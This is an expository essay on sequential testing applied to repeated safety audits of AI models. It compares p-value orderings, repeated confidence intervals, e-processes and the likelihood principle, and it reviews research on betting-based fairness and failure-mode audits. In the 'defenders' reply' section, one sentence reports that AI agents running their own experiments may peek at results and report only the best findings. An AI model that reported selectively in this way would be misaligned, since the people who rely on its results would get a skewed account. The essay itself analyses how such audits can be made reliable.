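The argument for likelihood ratios comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If there is just one alternative to the null hypothesis, the test most likely to detect that alternative ranks results by their likelihood ratio. B's 9 failures in 400 prompts are about 53 times as probable at a failure rate of 2.25% as at 5%. A's 4 failures in 200 are about 11 times as probable at 2% as at 5%. On this measure B has given more evidence of meeting the standard, and it is hard to see why its extra 200 prompts should count against it.

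However, the lemma does not determine which ordering to use. Levin, Emerson and Emerson (2013) point out in *An Evaluation of Inferential Procedures for Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs* that investigators usually care about a range of possible effects, and that no single ordering is best against all of them once a trial can stop early. They therefore treat the choice as practical and compare how the orderings perform.

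Effect size has a different attraction, which is that it measures what people want to know. Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen (2005), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, describe a sepsis trial with 1,700 patients. Its sponsors hoped that an antibody would cut deaths within 28 days from 30% to 23%. They were surprised to learn that a reduction of about 4 percentage points would be statistically significant. Their medical director thought a reduction that small would not matter clinically. Apparently they had seen the threshold only as a z-score and a p-value. Emerson and colleagues were discussing where to put stopping boundaries, but the same reasoning supports ranking results by effect size.

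The equivalent problem in an audit arises with very large samples. A model with 450 failures in 10,000 prompts has a z-score of 2.29, which ranks it above A, although its failure rate is 4.5% and A's is 2%. A regulator who wants the safest models might reasonably prefer A. But ranking by failure rate can overrate small samples. An audit of 59 prompts with no failures would rank above one with a single failure in 800, even though a borderline model has a 4.8% chance of the first result and less than one chance in a quadrillion of the second.

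Score ordering is attractive mainly because it suits O'Brien–Fleming tests. As Emerson and colleagues note, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary is constant on the scale of the running total, just as a Pocock boundary is constant on the z-score scale. In an O'Brien–Fleming trial without early stopping for failure, every pass therefore has a higher score than every failure. According to Levin and colleagues, Chang, Gould and Snapinn observed in 1995 that one general family of orderings would become likelihood-ratio ordering in a Pocock trial and score ordering in an O'Brien–Fleming trial. Levin and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to base the ordering on the boundary when nobody has checked how the two orderings compare.

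### How the orderings compare in practice

Sometimes the choice of ordering makes little difference. In the MUSEC trial of cannabis extract, the pass mark at the first look was 2.797, and the trial finished at the second look with a z-score of 2.718. Any pass at the first look would therefore have had a higher z-score and a larger estimated effect than the actual result. Stagewise, likelihood-ratio and sample-mean ordering all give a p-value of 0.0048. Score ordering gives 0.0028, because some first-look passes would have had a smaller running total than the actual result.

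The differences are larger when a trial has already used much of its false-positive risk before it stops. In the two-look trial with a constant pass mark, a second-look stagewise p-value can't be below 0.0147, the chance of a false pass at the first look. This matters because, as Levin and colleagues explain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) occasionally approves a treatment based on one trial, if the evidence is about as strong as that of two independent successes. Two one-sided results at 0.025 give a combined threshold of 0.025², or 0.000625. No second-look result in the two-look trial could meet that threshold under stagewise ordering, but a z-score of 3.5 meets it easily under likelihood-ratio ordering.

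Levin and colleagues made the most detailed of these comparisons. They studied trials that can change their sample size partway through according to a rule fixed in advance. Some of their designs started from O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and others from Pocock's. The number of looks ranged from two to eight, and the trials could grow by 25% to 100%. For each design, they simulated 10,000 trials at each of many true effect sizes.

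Likelihood-ratio ordering performed best on most measures. Its confidence intervals were typically 1% to 10% shorter than those from sample-mean ordering or from a "conditional error" method built on stagewise p-values. Achieving a 10% reduction by recruiting more patients would require a sample more than 20% larger. Likelihood-ratio ordering also raised the chance of a p-value below 0.001 or 0.000625 by up to 20 percentage points. A more direct extension of stagewise ordering produced much longer intervals than the other methods.

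These results probably overstate the case against stagewise ordering in ordinary group sequential trials. When a trial can change its sample size, there are many ways to define a "stage", and Levin and colleagues tried three. Stagewise ordering also loses its main practical advantage in such trials, because its p-values depend on what the trial would have done after different interim results. But Levin and colleagues cite Chang, Gould and Snapinn, and a later study by Gillen and Emerson, as evidence that stagewise ordering performs similarly poorly on low p-values in ordinary group sequential trials.

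Cook (2002), in *P-Value Adjustment in Sequential Clinical Trials*, also preferred to rank by z-score. Most practitioners use stagewise ordering instead, and the recent guidance by Robertson and colleagues uses it for confidence intervals at the end of a trial.

Even Levin and colleagues do not recommend likelihood-ratio ordering for every purpose. A test based on it can give a statistically significant result when the observed effect is too small to matter to patients. Sample-mean ordering did better when they counted only results that were both statistically significant and large enough to be clinically important. For estimating the effect, their best method was Whitehead's bias-adjusted mean, which doesn't need an ordering. It finds the true effect for which the expected average under the stopping rule equals the observed average.

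### Passes with p-values that are too large

A in the table passed a test with a 3.8% false-pass risk, but its p-value under score ordering is 0.11 because some programmes that fail rank level with or above it. A model with 12, 13 or 14 failures in 400 prompts fails the second look, but it has at least 6 fewer failures than the expected 20, so it scores at least as high as A. The p-value has to include the probability of those results.

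SAS warns that the same thing can happen under likelihood-ratio ordering when a programme can end in failure with a higher z-score than an earlier pass mark. This is impossible in most trials without early stopping for failure, because the pass mark stays constant or falls over time, so a final result that fails has a lower z-score than any pass.

Repeated audits are different because the pass mark must get stricter when the number of attempts isn't fixed. Under the error-spending schedule that halves the remaining risk at each audit, the number of failures allowed falls from 3 at the first audit to none at the seventh. If the programme ends after ten audits, a developer with 2 failures in the tenth does not pass, but likelihood-ratio ordering still ranks that result above a first-audit pass with 3 failures. It gives the first-audit pass a p-value of 0.032, although the whole schedule has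 only a 2.4% chance of passing a borderline model. Stagewise ordering gives the same pass a p-value of 0.009.

Supporters of the other orderings can answer that this is a problem with the test. Levin and colleagues note that investigators can define significance by the p-value or choose pass marks that match the ordering. They chose matching pass marks in their simulations because otherwise the confidence interval contradicted the test, often in about 5% of trials and in some designs in nearly 15%. This answer works if the statistician picks the ordering before anyone sets the pass marks. If a regulator has already published the marks, a developer could pass and then have to report a p-value that looks like a failure.

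A confidence set, which contains the effects that a test does not reject, can also have gaps. Robertson and colleagues cite Rosner and Tsiatis, and Emerson and Fleming, as warning that orderings other than stagewise can produce such gaps. Levin and colleagues prove that sample-mean ordering always gives an unbroken interval in the designs they study, but they could find neither a proof nor a counterexample for likelihood-ratio ordering, which ranks results differently for each hypothetical effect. In their simulations of two-stage trials, the nominal 95% intervals from likelihood-ratio ordering contained the true effect between 94.5% and 95.3% of the time, so any gaps had little effect on coverage.

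### Audits that never took place

The most serious drawback for a developer who keeps auditing is that these p-values depend on looks nobody has taken. SAS therefore requires the information level of every planned look before it will use likelihood-ratio or sample-mean ordering. According to Levin and colleagues, this dependence is one of the main reasons Jennison and Turnbull, who wrote the standard textbook, prefer stagewise ordering. Trial monitoring committees schedule their meetings by date, so nobody knows in advance how much data each later look will have.

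In a trial with accumulating data and few looks, the effect can be small. A trial that stops with a z-score of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.0013 if the investigators planned only that look. If they had also planned a second look of the kind described at the start of this section, likelihood-ratio ordering would raise the p-value to 0.0019.

With fresh samples the effect is much larger. Developer C failed three audits of 200 prompts and passed the fourth with 3 failures. If the auditor ranks programmes by the result of the audit at which they stopped, all three alternatives to stagewise ordering agree, because every audit is the same size and fewer failures means a better z-score, rate and score. The results at least as extreme as C's are then all programmes that stop on an audit with 3 failures or fewer. A borderline model reaches audit *j* with probability 0.9736^(*j*−1), and then has a 0.0090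 chance of 3 failures or fewer. If the rules permit at most *K* audits, the p-value is

$$p = 0.0090 \sum_{j=1}^{K} 0.9736^{\,j-1} = 0.0090 \times \frac{1 - 0.9736^{K}}{0.0264}$$

The table gives this p-value for C, for a version of C with no failures in the fourth audit, and for A, who passed the first audit with 4 failures. The pass mark is 4 failures throughout.

| Most audits permitted | C: 3 failures at the fourth | No failures at the fourth | A: 4 failures at the first |
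|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.0002 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.051 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.0006 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0.34 | 0.0013 | 1 |
| Stagewise, any limit | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.026 |

C's result is significant at the 5% level if the limit was five audits but not if it was six, even though C stopped after four in both cases. C does better under the alternative ranking than under stagewise ordering if the limit was ten audits or fewer, and worse if it was eleven or more.

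With a constant pass mark and no limit on attempts, a borderline model is certain to pass eventually, so the p-value measures only how good the final pass is compared with other passes. About 34% of a borderline model's passes have 3 failures or fewer (0.0090 / 0.0264), which gives the p-value of 0.34. A's pass has the most failures that the rules accept, so every pass is at least as extreme, and A's p-value is 1.

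The alternatives do best on the flawless fourth audit. Stagewise ordering gives it a p-value of 0.077, but ranking by the passed audit gives 0.0013 even with no limit on the number of audits. A borderline model would almost never record zero failures in 200 prompts, and unlimited attempts don't change that much, because most such models would stop earlier with a less impressive pass.

Still, the argument from strength of evidence doesn't really justify ranking by the passed audit alone. Someone who wants all the evidence to count should also count C's 32 earlier failures. Over all 800 prompts, C's z-score is 0.81, far below A's 1.95 and B's 2.52. Statisticians developed these orderings for trials in which the final z-score automatically includes the earlier data. An auditor who scores each sample separately has to pool the results to do the same.

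Error spending solves much of the problem with open-ended programmes by capping the total chance of a false pass. Under the halving schedule with ten audits, a flawless fourth audit would have a p-value of about 0.0003 if results are ranked by strength of evidence, compared with 0.020 under stagewise ordering. An auditor who uses the smaller figure still needs to know the pass marks for the six audits the developer never took.

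## The case for measures that hold under any stopping rule

All the orderings described so far rely on a stopping rule that is set in advance and followed, but real programmes often depart from theirs. A committee may end a trial because of a side effect, and a developer may stop auditing because the product has to launch. Repeated confidence intervals, from clinical trials, and e-processes, from the mathematics of betting, give results that hold whatever the reason for stopping.

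### Repeated confidence intervals and p-values

Jennison and Turnbull introduced repeated confidence intervals in 1984 and developed them further in 1989. The investigators calculate an interval at every look, and the whole series has to be right at once. Robertson and colleagues state the condition for a trial with at most *K* looks as

$$P_\theta(\theta \in I_k \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K) = 1 - \alpha$$

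where *θ* is the true effect and *I*ₖ is the interval at look *k*. If 95% of trials have no wrong interval anywhere in the series, then the interval at the look where a trial stopped is right at least 95% of the time, whoever stopped it and why. A final stagewise interval has that guarantee only if the trial stopped according to its rule.

Each repeated interval contains every hypothetical effect that a group sequential test would not reject at that look. With normal data, the interval is the estimated effect plus or minus the pass mark times the standard error. In the MUSEC trial of cannabis extract, the pass marks were 2.797 at the first look and 1.977 at the second, while an ordinary 95% interval uses 1.96. The first repeated interval is therefore 43% wider than an ordinary one, and the second is less than 1% wider. The first runs from 0.26 standard errors below zero to 5.34 above. If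 the sponsor had cancelled the trial at that point, this interval would still have been valid, but the trial would have had no stagewise p-value.

Someone might stop the trial at any look, so repeated intervals have to be right at every one. This makes them wider than a stagewise interval, which has to be right only once, at the end.

A repeated p-value comes from the same test. *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Group Sequential Test Procedures* (2026) defines it as the overall error rate at which the current result would fall exactly on the pass mark for the current look. In the two-look trial with a constant pass mark of 2.178, a z-score of 2.2 at the first look has a repeated p-value of 0.024, and a z-score of 3.5 at the second has one of 0.0004. Under stagewise ordering, the p-values were 0.014 and 0.015. The repeated p-value is much smaller for the stronger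 result, and would be even if the investigators had ignored a pass at the first look and carried on.

Repeated intervals still need a planned set of looks. Their pass marks come from a test designed for a certain number of looks with certain amounts of data, so an unplanned look has no pass mark. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes how Jennison and Turnbull's 1989 paper built its intervals from shares of the error rate that add up to *α*, the same idea as error spending. The paper also argued that medical trials need flexibility to stop before their planned maximum.

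Error shares can remove the limit on the number of audits when each audit uses a fresh sample. Under the halving schedule, the repeated p-value at audit *k* is 2^*k* times the nominal p-value. Developer C's repeated p-value at its fourth audit is therefore 16 × 0.0090 = 0.14. A flawless fourth audit would get 0.0006, far below the 0.020 that stagewise ordering gives it under the same schedule. But the auditor has to fix the shares before the first result, and C's 32 earlier failures still don't affect its p-value.

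### Betting against the null hypothesis

E-processes use all the data and need no schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains them through a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis as each result arrives. If the null is true, the bettor cannot expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence against the null.

In the running example, suppose the bettor thinks the true failure rate is 2%, not 5% or more. Each response multiplies the bettor's wealth by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that response at a 2% failure rate divided by its probability at 5%. A harmless response multiplies wealth by 0.98/0.95, or 1.032, and a harmful one by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, so one harmful response cancels the gains from about 29 harmless ones.

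For a model at exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1.0316 = 1, so the game is fair. For a worse model it is below 1. At a true rate of 7%, for instance, it is 0.987. In symbols, if *E*ₜ is the wealth after *t* responses, then under the null hypothesis

$$\mathbb{E}[E_t \mid \text{all results up to } t-1] \le E_{t-1}$$

A process that satisfies this condition is called a supermartingale. If it also starts at 1 and never goes negative, it is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. The general definition of an e-process also allows processes that always stay at or below such a supermartingale.

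The guarantee about stopping comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939:

$$P_0\left(E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20. The average final wealth is at least $20 times the chance of reaching it. In a game that never favours the bettor, the average can't exceed the $1 starting stake, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds whenever the developer stops, so an auditor can check the wealth after each prompt and declare a pass when it first reaches $20.

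Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives an always-valid p-value. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed these p-values for people who compare two versions of a web page and watch the results come in. Users can stop whenever they choose, and the error rate still holds.

This approach doesn't require a ranking of possible final results. A higher peak in wealth does give a smaller p-value, but nobody has to add up the probabilities of all the programmes that would have ranked higher. The auditor therefore needs no list of pass marks or planned looks. The auditor does have to fix the terms of each bet before seeing the response it applies to. (Many Bayesians go further and hold that the stopping rule has no bearing on the evidence at all.)

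### The running example as a bet

Developer C's fourth audit multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 29, so that audit would look like a pass if reported alone. The first three audits multiply the wealth by 0.015, 0.099 and 0.0058. Over all four, it falls from $1 to $0.00025. It is never above $1 at the end of an audit, so the always-valid p-value is 1.

The table compares the three developers, with the bettor's wealth checked only at the end of each audit. The repeated p-values use the halving schedule, and the stagewise p-values use the constant pass mark of 4, with each sample scored separately.

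| Developer | Failures in each audit | Final wealth | Always-valid p-value | Repeated p-value | Stagewise p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 11 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| B | 5, 4 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 0.052 |
| C | 11, 9, 12, 3 | 0.00025 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.086 |

Only B reaches 20, and B also had the strongest pooled evidence. A's single audit met the constant pass mark, but it doesn't give the bettor enough to rule out luck when the developer could have stopped at any time.

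Near misses add to the bettor's wealth, which answers the main complaint about stagewise ordering on fresh samples. A developer who recorded 5 failures in each of three audits would miss the constant pass mark by one every time. The bettor's wealth would be 4.4, 19 and 85 after the three audits, so the developer would pass at the third.

Carrying all the earlier results forward can also be harsh on a developer that later fixes its model. After three bad audits, C's bettor has less than a thousandth of a cent left. If C then brought the true failure rate down to 2%, the bettor would need about 1,200 more prompts on average to reach $20.

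One solution is to split the starting stake among several bettors who begin at different audits. Zhou and colleagues use this idea in their tests of AI systems, where an auditor may need some time to find a weakness. Suppose half of the dollar goes on a bet that starts with the first audit, a quarter on one that starts with the second, and so on. After C's fourth audit, the bets are worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.00025) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.017) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.17) + \tfrac{1}{16}(29) + \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 1.9$$

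where the last sixteenth is money not yet staked. Almost all of the total comes from the bet that started with the fourth audit. C still falls far short of 20. A flawless fourth audit would have brought the total to 32, which is a pass with a p-value of 0.031.

Splitting the stake makes an early pass harder. Only half of the money is bet on the first audit, so passing then requires 2 failures or fewer. The mixture is also natural to interpret only if the model improved at some point, and then it matters which version the pass applies to.

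The choice of bet also matters. With a bet on 2%, the bettor's wealth grows in the long run only if the true failure rate is below 3.3%. A model at 4% meets the standard, but the bettor would lose money on it over time. A bet on 4% would make money on that model, but the evidence would build so slowly that reaching $20 would take about 2,700 prompts.

### What researchers have done with AI audits

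In 2023, researchers were already using such bets to check AI systems for unequal treatment. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give the bettor one prediction from each of two groups at every step. The wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_t^0 - \hat{Y}_t^1)$$

where the two *Ŷ* terms are the model's outputs for the two groups and *λ*ₜ is the size and direction of the bet, set before the outputs arrive. If the groups have equal average outputs, the average multiplier is 1. If they differ by Δ, the expected time to detection is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²*α*)), so halving the gap makes this bound a little more than four times as large. Chugg and colleagues tried the method on credit-default and US census data. They also extended it to data that arrive in uneven batches and to models that change over time.

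Chugg and colleagues' procedure has one step that a developer who keeps auditing could easily misuse. If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches 1/*α*, the auditor may draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and reject the null hypothesis if the wealth is at least *U*/*α*. This adds power, but the error guarantee holds only if the auditor does it once. Chugg and colleagues advise waiting to draw *U* if more data might come in later.

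The null hypothesis in this work is that the model is fair, so Ville's inequality limits false accusations but not false passes. To use the method for certification, the auditor would have to bet against non-compliance, as in the running example.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) let an audit conclude that a model complies. Their auditor queries the model one case at a time and calculates a generalised likelihood ratio, which compares the best-fitting unfair explanation of the data with the best-fitting fair one. A gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women counts as fair. The auditor reports a violation if the ratio rises to 16 and compliance if it falls to 0.21, and otherwise continues for up to 4,000 queries.

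This audit has no guarantee at arbitrary stopping times. Pitsiorlas and colleagues call their thresholds "operational" and claim no exact error rates. The audit calculates its ratio using whichever unfair explanation best fits the data already seen, so the ratio's expected value can exceed 1 under the null hypothesis and Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Even nominally, the formula for the compliance threshold allows a 20% chance of missing a violation. A ratio of 0.21 means that the data favour fairness by less than 5 to 1, while a 5% e-process test requires 20 to 1.

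In 20 runs per setting, the sequential audit worked well when the violation was large. In one census dataset, a model approved men and women at rates 17 percentage points apart, and the audit caught this in every run, after an average of 191 queries. For a model with a 9-point gap in another dataset, the audit used 2,349 queries on average and caught the violation in 75% of runs, while an audit with a fixed sample of 4,000 queries caught it in every run. The hardest cases compared only people who actually had high incomes, where the gap was about 8 points and the sequential audit found it in 20% to 30% of runs.

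Most of the failures were inconclusive rather than wrong, and the audit found none of the violating models in this comparison compliant. In one setting, it classified a compliant model as violating in 2 of 20 runs. That is twice the nominal 5%, but 20 runs are too few to show that the true rate is above 5%.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to what a certification scheme needs, because they have proper e-processes for both failing and passing a model. Their auditor may choose each test case in light of all earlier results. One e-process tests the model's null, that the model has no "failure mode" (a group of inputs, at least 5% of the total, on which it performs poorly). The other tests the auditor's null, that the auditor's strategy will find one. The model fails if the first e-process reaches 20 before the second does, and passes if the second reaches 20 first.

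The second bettor has to wait until the auditor has used up an agreed search budget of *m* cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can pass a model more often than the test's own error rate, because good results may only mean that the auditor hasn't found the weak spot yet. In the main experiment, *m* was 40.

That experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The target accuracy was 85%, and in the worst case the simulated model got only 25% to 40% of the chemistry questions right. The experiment ran each method through 100 simulated audits per setting, with up to 250 cases per audit. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could expose it with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find the group during the audit generally needed more. The best of their tests combined odds that adapted to the results with a mixture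 over starting points.

Zhou and colleagues say that their tests can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This appears to refer to failing a model, since passing one must take longer. With a target of 85%, a correct answer multiplies the second bettor's wealth by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so reaching a wealth of 20 takes at least 19 correct answers in a row. With a 40-case search beforehand, passing takes at least 59 cases.

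A second experiment audited a language model that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor was not told the categories, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often. In the first experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans did worse and often passed models that had a failure mode. Those passes were statistically correct, but a customer could easily mistake them for evidence that the model was sound.

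### The cost in power

A test that allows for every possible stopping time has to be conservative at any particular one. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. An e-value procedure gave a false positive in 2.2% of them, less than half the permitted 5%.

Sokolova and Sokolov measured how much this caution reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They simulated trials with 200 patients in each arm and a permitted false-positive rate of 2.5%. The group sequential tests used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries.

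| Response rates, control and treatment | Looks | Power of e-process | Power of group sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 45% | 20 | 72% | 86% |
| 30% and 45% | 5 | 69% | 87% |
| 30% and 40% | 5 | 26% | 55% |
| 10% and 30% | 5 | 98% | 99.9% |

The loss is small when the effect is large but becomes severe as the effect shrinks. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial based on RECOVERY, which found that dexamethasone reduced deaths from COVID-19. With 2,000 patients per arm and death rates of 25.7% and 22.9%, the e-process had a 31% chance of detecting the benefit. The usual formula gives a single conventional analysis of the same size about a 54% chance.

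These figures are for a well-chosen bet. In the trial with 20 looks, a bettor who staked 10% of current wealth on each pair of patients, instead of the best 31%, detected the effect just 12% of the time.

Sokolova and Sokolov report that the advantage reverses under continuous monitoring, where the power of the group sequential test falls to 10%. This result looks like an artefact. The test's false-positive rate in that simulation was 4.3%, although they had supposedly recalibrated it to 2.5%. If both treated patients in the first two pairs respond and neither control does, the estimated standard error is zero and the z-score is infinite. That happens 4.4% of the time without a treatment effect and 9.9% of the time with one, which almost exactly matches the reported 4.3% and 10%.

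Other comparisons are more mixed. In the simulations in *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), an e-value test tended to do better than the O'Brien–Fleming method for larger effects and rejected about as often as Pocock's method. The paper also cites a 2020 study of survival data by ter Schure and colleagues, in which group sequential tests with a maximum sample size tended to have more power than open-ended e-value tests.

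The running example shows a similar loss of power. The two-look design from the previous section, with pass marks of 4 failures in 200 and 11 in 400, passes a model with a true failure rate of 2% about 91% of the time and a borderline model 3.8% of the time. The bettor's wealth reaches 20 with up to 3 failures in 200 or up to 9 in 400. Under this rule, the 2% model passes only 75% of the time and the borderline model 1.2%.

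But a developer who fails both looks of the two-look design has no attempts left, while the bettor can keep auditing. With a third and a fourth audit, the 2% model's chance of passing rises to 92% and then 97%, while the borderline model's chance is still only 1.5%. The error-spending schedule on fresh samples passes the 2% model 81% of the time in up to four audits. The e-process does better mainly because it keeps the earlier data.

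### The defenders' reply

Defenders of e-processes say that comparing them with a test designed for a fixed set of looks misses their purpose. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states that e-processes lose power at any single time. In exchange, the same test has its stated power at every time, and nobody has to guess in advance when to look.

Lindon, of Netflix, makes the practical version of this argument in *ERCIM News* (2026). Software companies first release an update to a small share of devices and watch for faults as the data come in. They want to stop a bad release immediately, so a few scheduled looks would not suit them. Lindon adds that AI agents that run their own experiments will peek at results, follow up borderline findings and report the best ones, without intending to mislead. A developer's automated testing system could do the same with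 audits.

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) disputes that there has to be a loss of power at all. It starts from any valid test with a planned sample size *N*. After *n* observations, the auditor calculates the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, that the planned test will end in a rejection:

$$\phi'_n = \mathbb{E}_0[\phi_N \mid X_1, \dots, X_n]$$

Here *φ*_N is 1 if the planned test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. The sequence is valid at any time up to *N*, and at *N* it gives the same result as the original test, so it has the same power there.

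Dividing this probability by its starting value turns it into a bettor's wealth, which can't recover once it reaches zero. Suppose developer C had planned a single test of 800 prompts with a pass mark of 29 failures, which a borderline model meets about 4% of the time. The wealth would start at $1 and end at either about $25 or nothing. C exceeded 29 failures during the third audit, so the chance of a pass would have fallen to zero then, and a fifth audit couldn't have added to the wealth.

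The likelihood-ratio bettor never loses all its wealth, because even a harmful response leaves 40% of it. A developer can therefore always run another audit and add it to the record. Anytime validity need not reduce power up to a planned sample size, and the loss of power in the simulations comes largely from being able to continue past that size.

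## The case that the stopping rule does not change the evidence

E-processes control the error rate whatever the developer's reason for stopping. Many Bayesian statisticians think that assessing the evidence requires no such protection, because the reason for stopping does not affect what the data show. Their argument rests on the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity.

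### From the likelihood principle to the stopping rule

According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood function contains all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity. If two experiments have proportional likelihood functions, they provide the same evidence. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher and George Barnard. It became prominent in 1962, when Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that most statisticians already accepted. One is that a sufficient statistic summarises all the evidence in an experiment. The other is that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. For example, if a coin toss sends a sample to a laboratory in New York instead of one in California, the California laboratory's accuracy doesn't matter. Statisticians still dispute Birnbaum's proof.

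The result about stopping rules takes one more step. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, splits the probability of a sequential experiment's outcome into two factors:

$$P_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_n, \text{ stop at } n) = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i)\right] \times s(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The first factor is the probability of the observations, given the true value *θ*. The second, *s*, is the probability of continuing after each earlier observation and stopping after the last. If the decision to continue or stop depends only on the data, *s* is the same for every *θ* and cancels when we compare any two values of *θ*.

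Developer C had 35 failures in 800 prompts, so C's likelihood function is proportional to *θ*³⁵(1 − *θ*)⁷⁶⁵, whether C planned to stop at the first pass or to run four audits regardless of the results. If C had tossed a coin after each failed audit to decide whether to go on, the probability of the whole record would be one eighth as large at every value of *θ*, so the likelihood function would keep the same shape.

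P-values can depend on the stopping rule even when the likelihood does not. Fletcher gives the example of a biologist who catches nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, and tests whether the two kinds are equally common. The p-value is 0.07 if the plan was to catch 12 flies and 0.03 if it was to continue until the third red-eyed fly. The likelihood is proportional to *θ*⁹(1 − *θ*)³ in both cases, where *θ* is the probability that a fly is white-eyed.

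The stopping rule does matter if it carries information missing from the recorded data. Zhou and Ji give the example of a trial whose investigators look at the data early because another trial of the same drug has succeeded. Similarly, if a developer stops auditing because of private test results, the decision to stop is evidence about the model. Berger and Wolpert address this by including such information in the data.

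### Results that never happened

A p-value includes the probabilities of results that nobody observed, and Berger and Wolpert think it should not. They describe a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations with a z-score of 2.0. The result is significant at the 5% level if the scientist had always planned to stop there. But the scientist would have collected another 100 if the first batch had fallen short, so the threshold is 2.18 and the scientist has to continue. The second batch brings the z-score to 2.2. If that had fallen short too, the scientist would have collected a third batch if a grant was renewed, so whether the result is significant depends on whether the grant is renewed.

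When the auditor ranked results by strength of evidence, C was in the same position, because its p-value depended on how many more audits the rules allowed. A stagewise p-value doesn't depend on future audits, but most of C's comes from passes that C could have had at the first three audits and didn't. On the likelihood view, those passes are irrelevant because the evidence from those audits is the actual counts.

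Barnard originally objected that a stopping rule is whatever the experimenter intended, which nobody else can know. Berger and Wolpert quote Francis Anscombe's 1963 verdict that "Sequential analysis is a hoax." Edwards, Lindman and Savage told psychologists the same year that they could properly collect data until they had proved or disproved their point, or until they ran out of "time, money, or patience".

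Berger and Wolpert also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a fair coin decides whether C stops at the first pass or after exactly four audits, and C's record is the same either way. An auditor who lets the stopping rule affect the estimate might put the failure rate at 3.4% in one case and 4.4% in the other. Reporting 3.9% in both cases would be more accurate on average, because the coin toss is unrelated to the model and the midpoint has a smaller expected squared error than a random choice between the two estimates. This is a good argument about estimates, but an audit also has to end in a pass or a fail, which can't be averaged.

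### The running example with a uniform prior

The likelihood function alone does not give the probability that a model meets the standard. For that, a Bayesian needs a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the audits. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to give the posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the probability that C's model is below the 5% limit is

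$$P(\theta < 0.05 \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\int_0^{0.05} \theta^{35}(1-\theta)^{765}\, d\theta}{\int_0^{1} \theta^{35}(1-\theta)^{765}\, d\theta} \approx 0.77$$

This probability was 31% after the first audit, 45% after the second, and 32% after the third. The fourth audit raised it to 77%, well short of the 95% that a cautious auditor might require. Developer A reaches 97% and developer B 99.6%.

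The fourth audit alone, with 3 failures in 200, would give C 99%. Under the likelihood principle, the auditor can ignore why C stopped, but not the results from the 600 earlier prompts. An auditor who never hears about those prompts will do the calculation correctly but with incomplete data.

### Armitage's objection

Armitage, who introduced stagewise ordering, argued against ignoring the stopping rule at a 1959 conference. The proceedings, Savage and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), record that he accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion. If someone deliberately keeps collecting data until they are far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether a Bayesian who ignored the stopping rule could be led to any conclusion at all. The problem later became known as sampling to a foregone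 conclusion, a phrase that Zhou and Ji trace to a 1966 paper by Jerome Cornfield.

For some priors, the answer to Armitage's question is yes. Suppose the data are normal and the prior is flat over the whole number line (an improper prior, since its total probability is infinite). The Bayesian 95% interval is then the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. Even if the true value is zero, an experimenter who keeps sampling until the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is certain to get there eventually, and the reported interval will then always exclude the true value.

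Berger and Wolpert accept this, but reply that the flat prior treats zero as no more plausible than any other value. A Bayesian who suspects that the true value may be exactly zero should give that possibility its own probability. If that probability is one half, and the other half is spread over a normal distribution with variance 10, then after 10,000 observations with a mean three standard errors from zero, the probability that the true value is zero is 78%. An ordinary test would reject zero with a p-value of 0.003.

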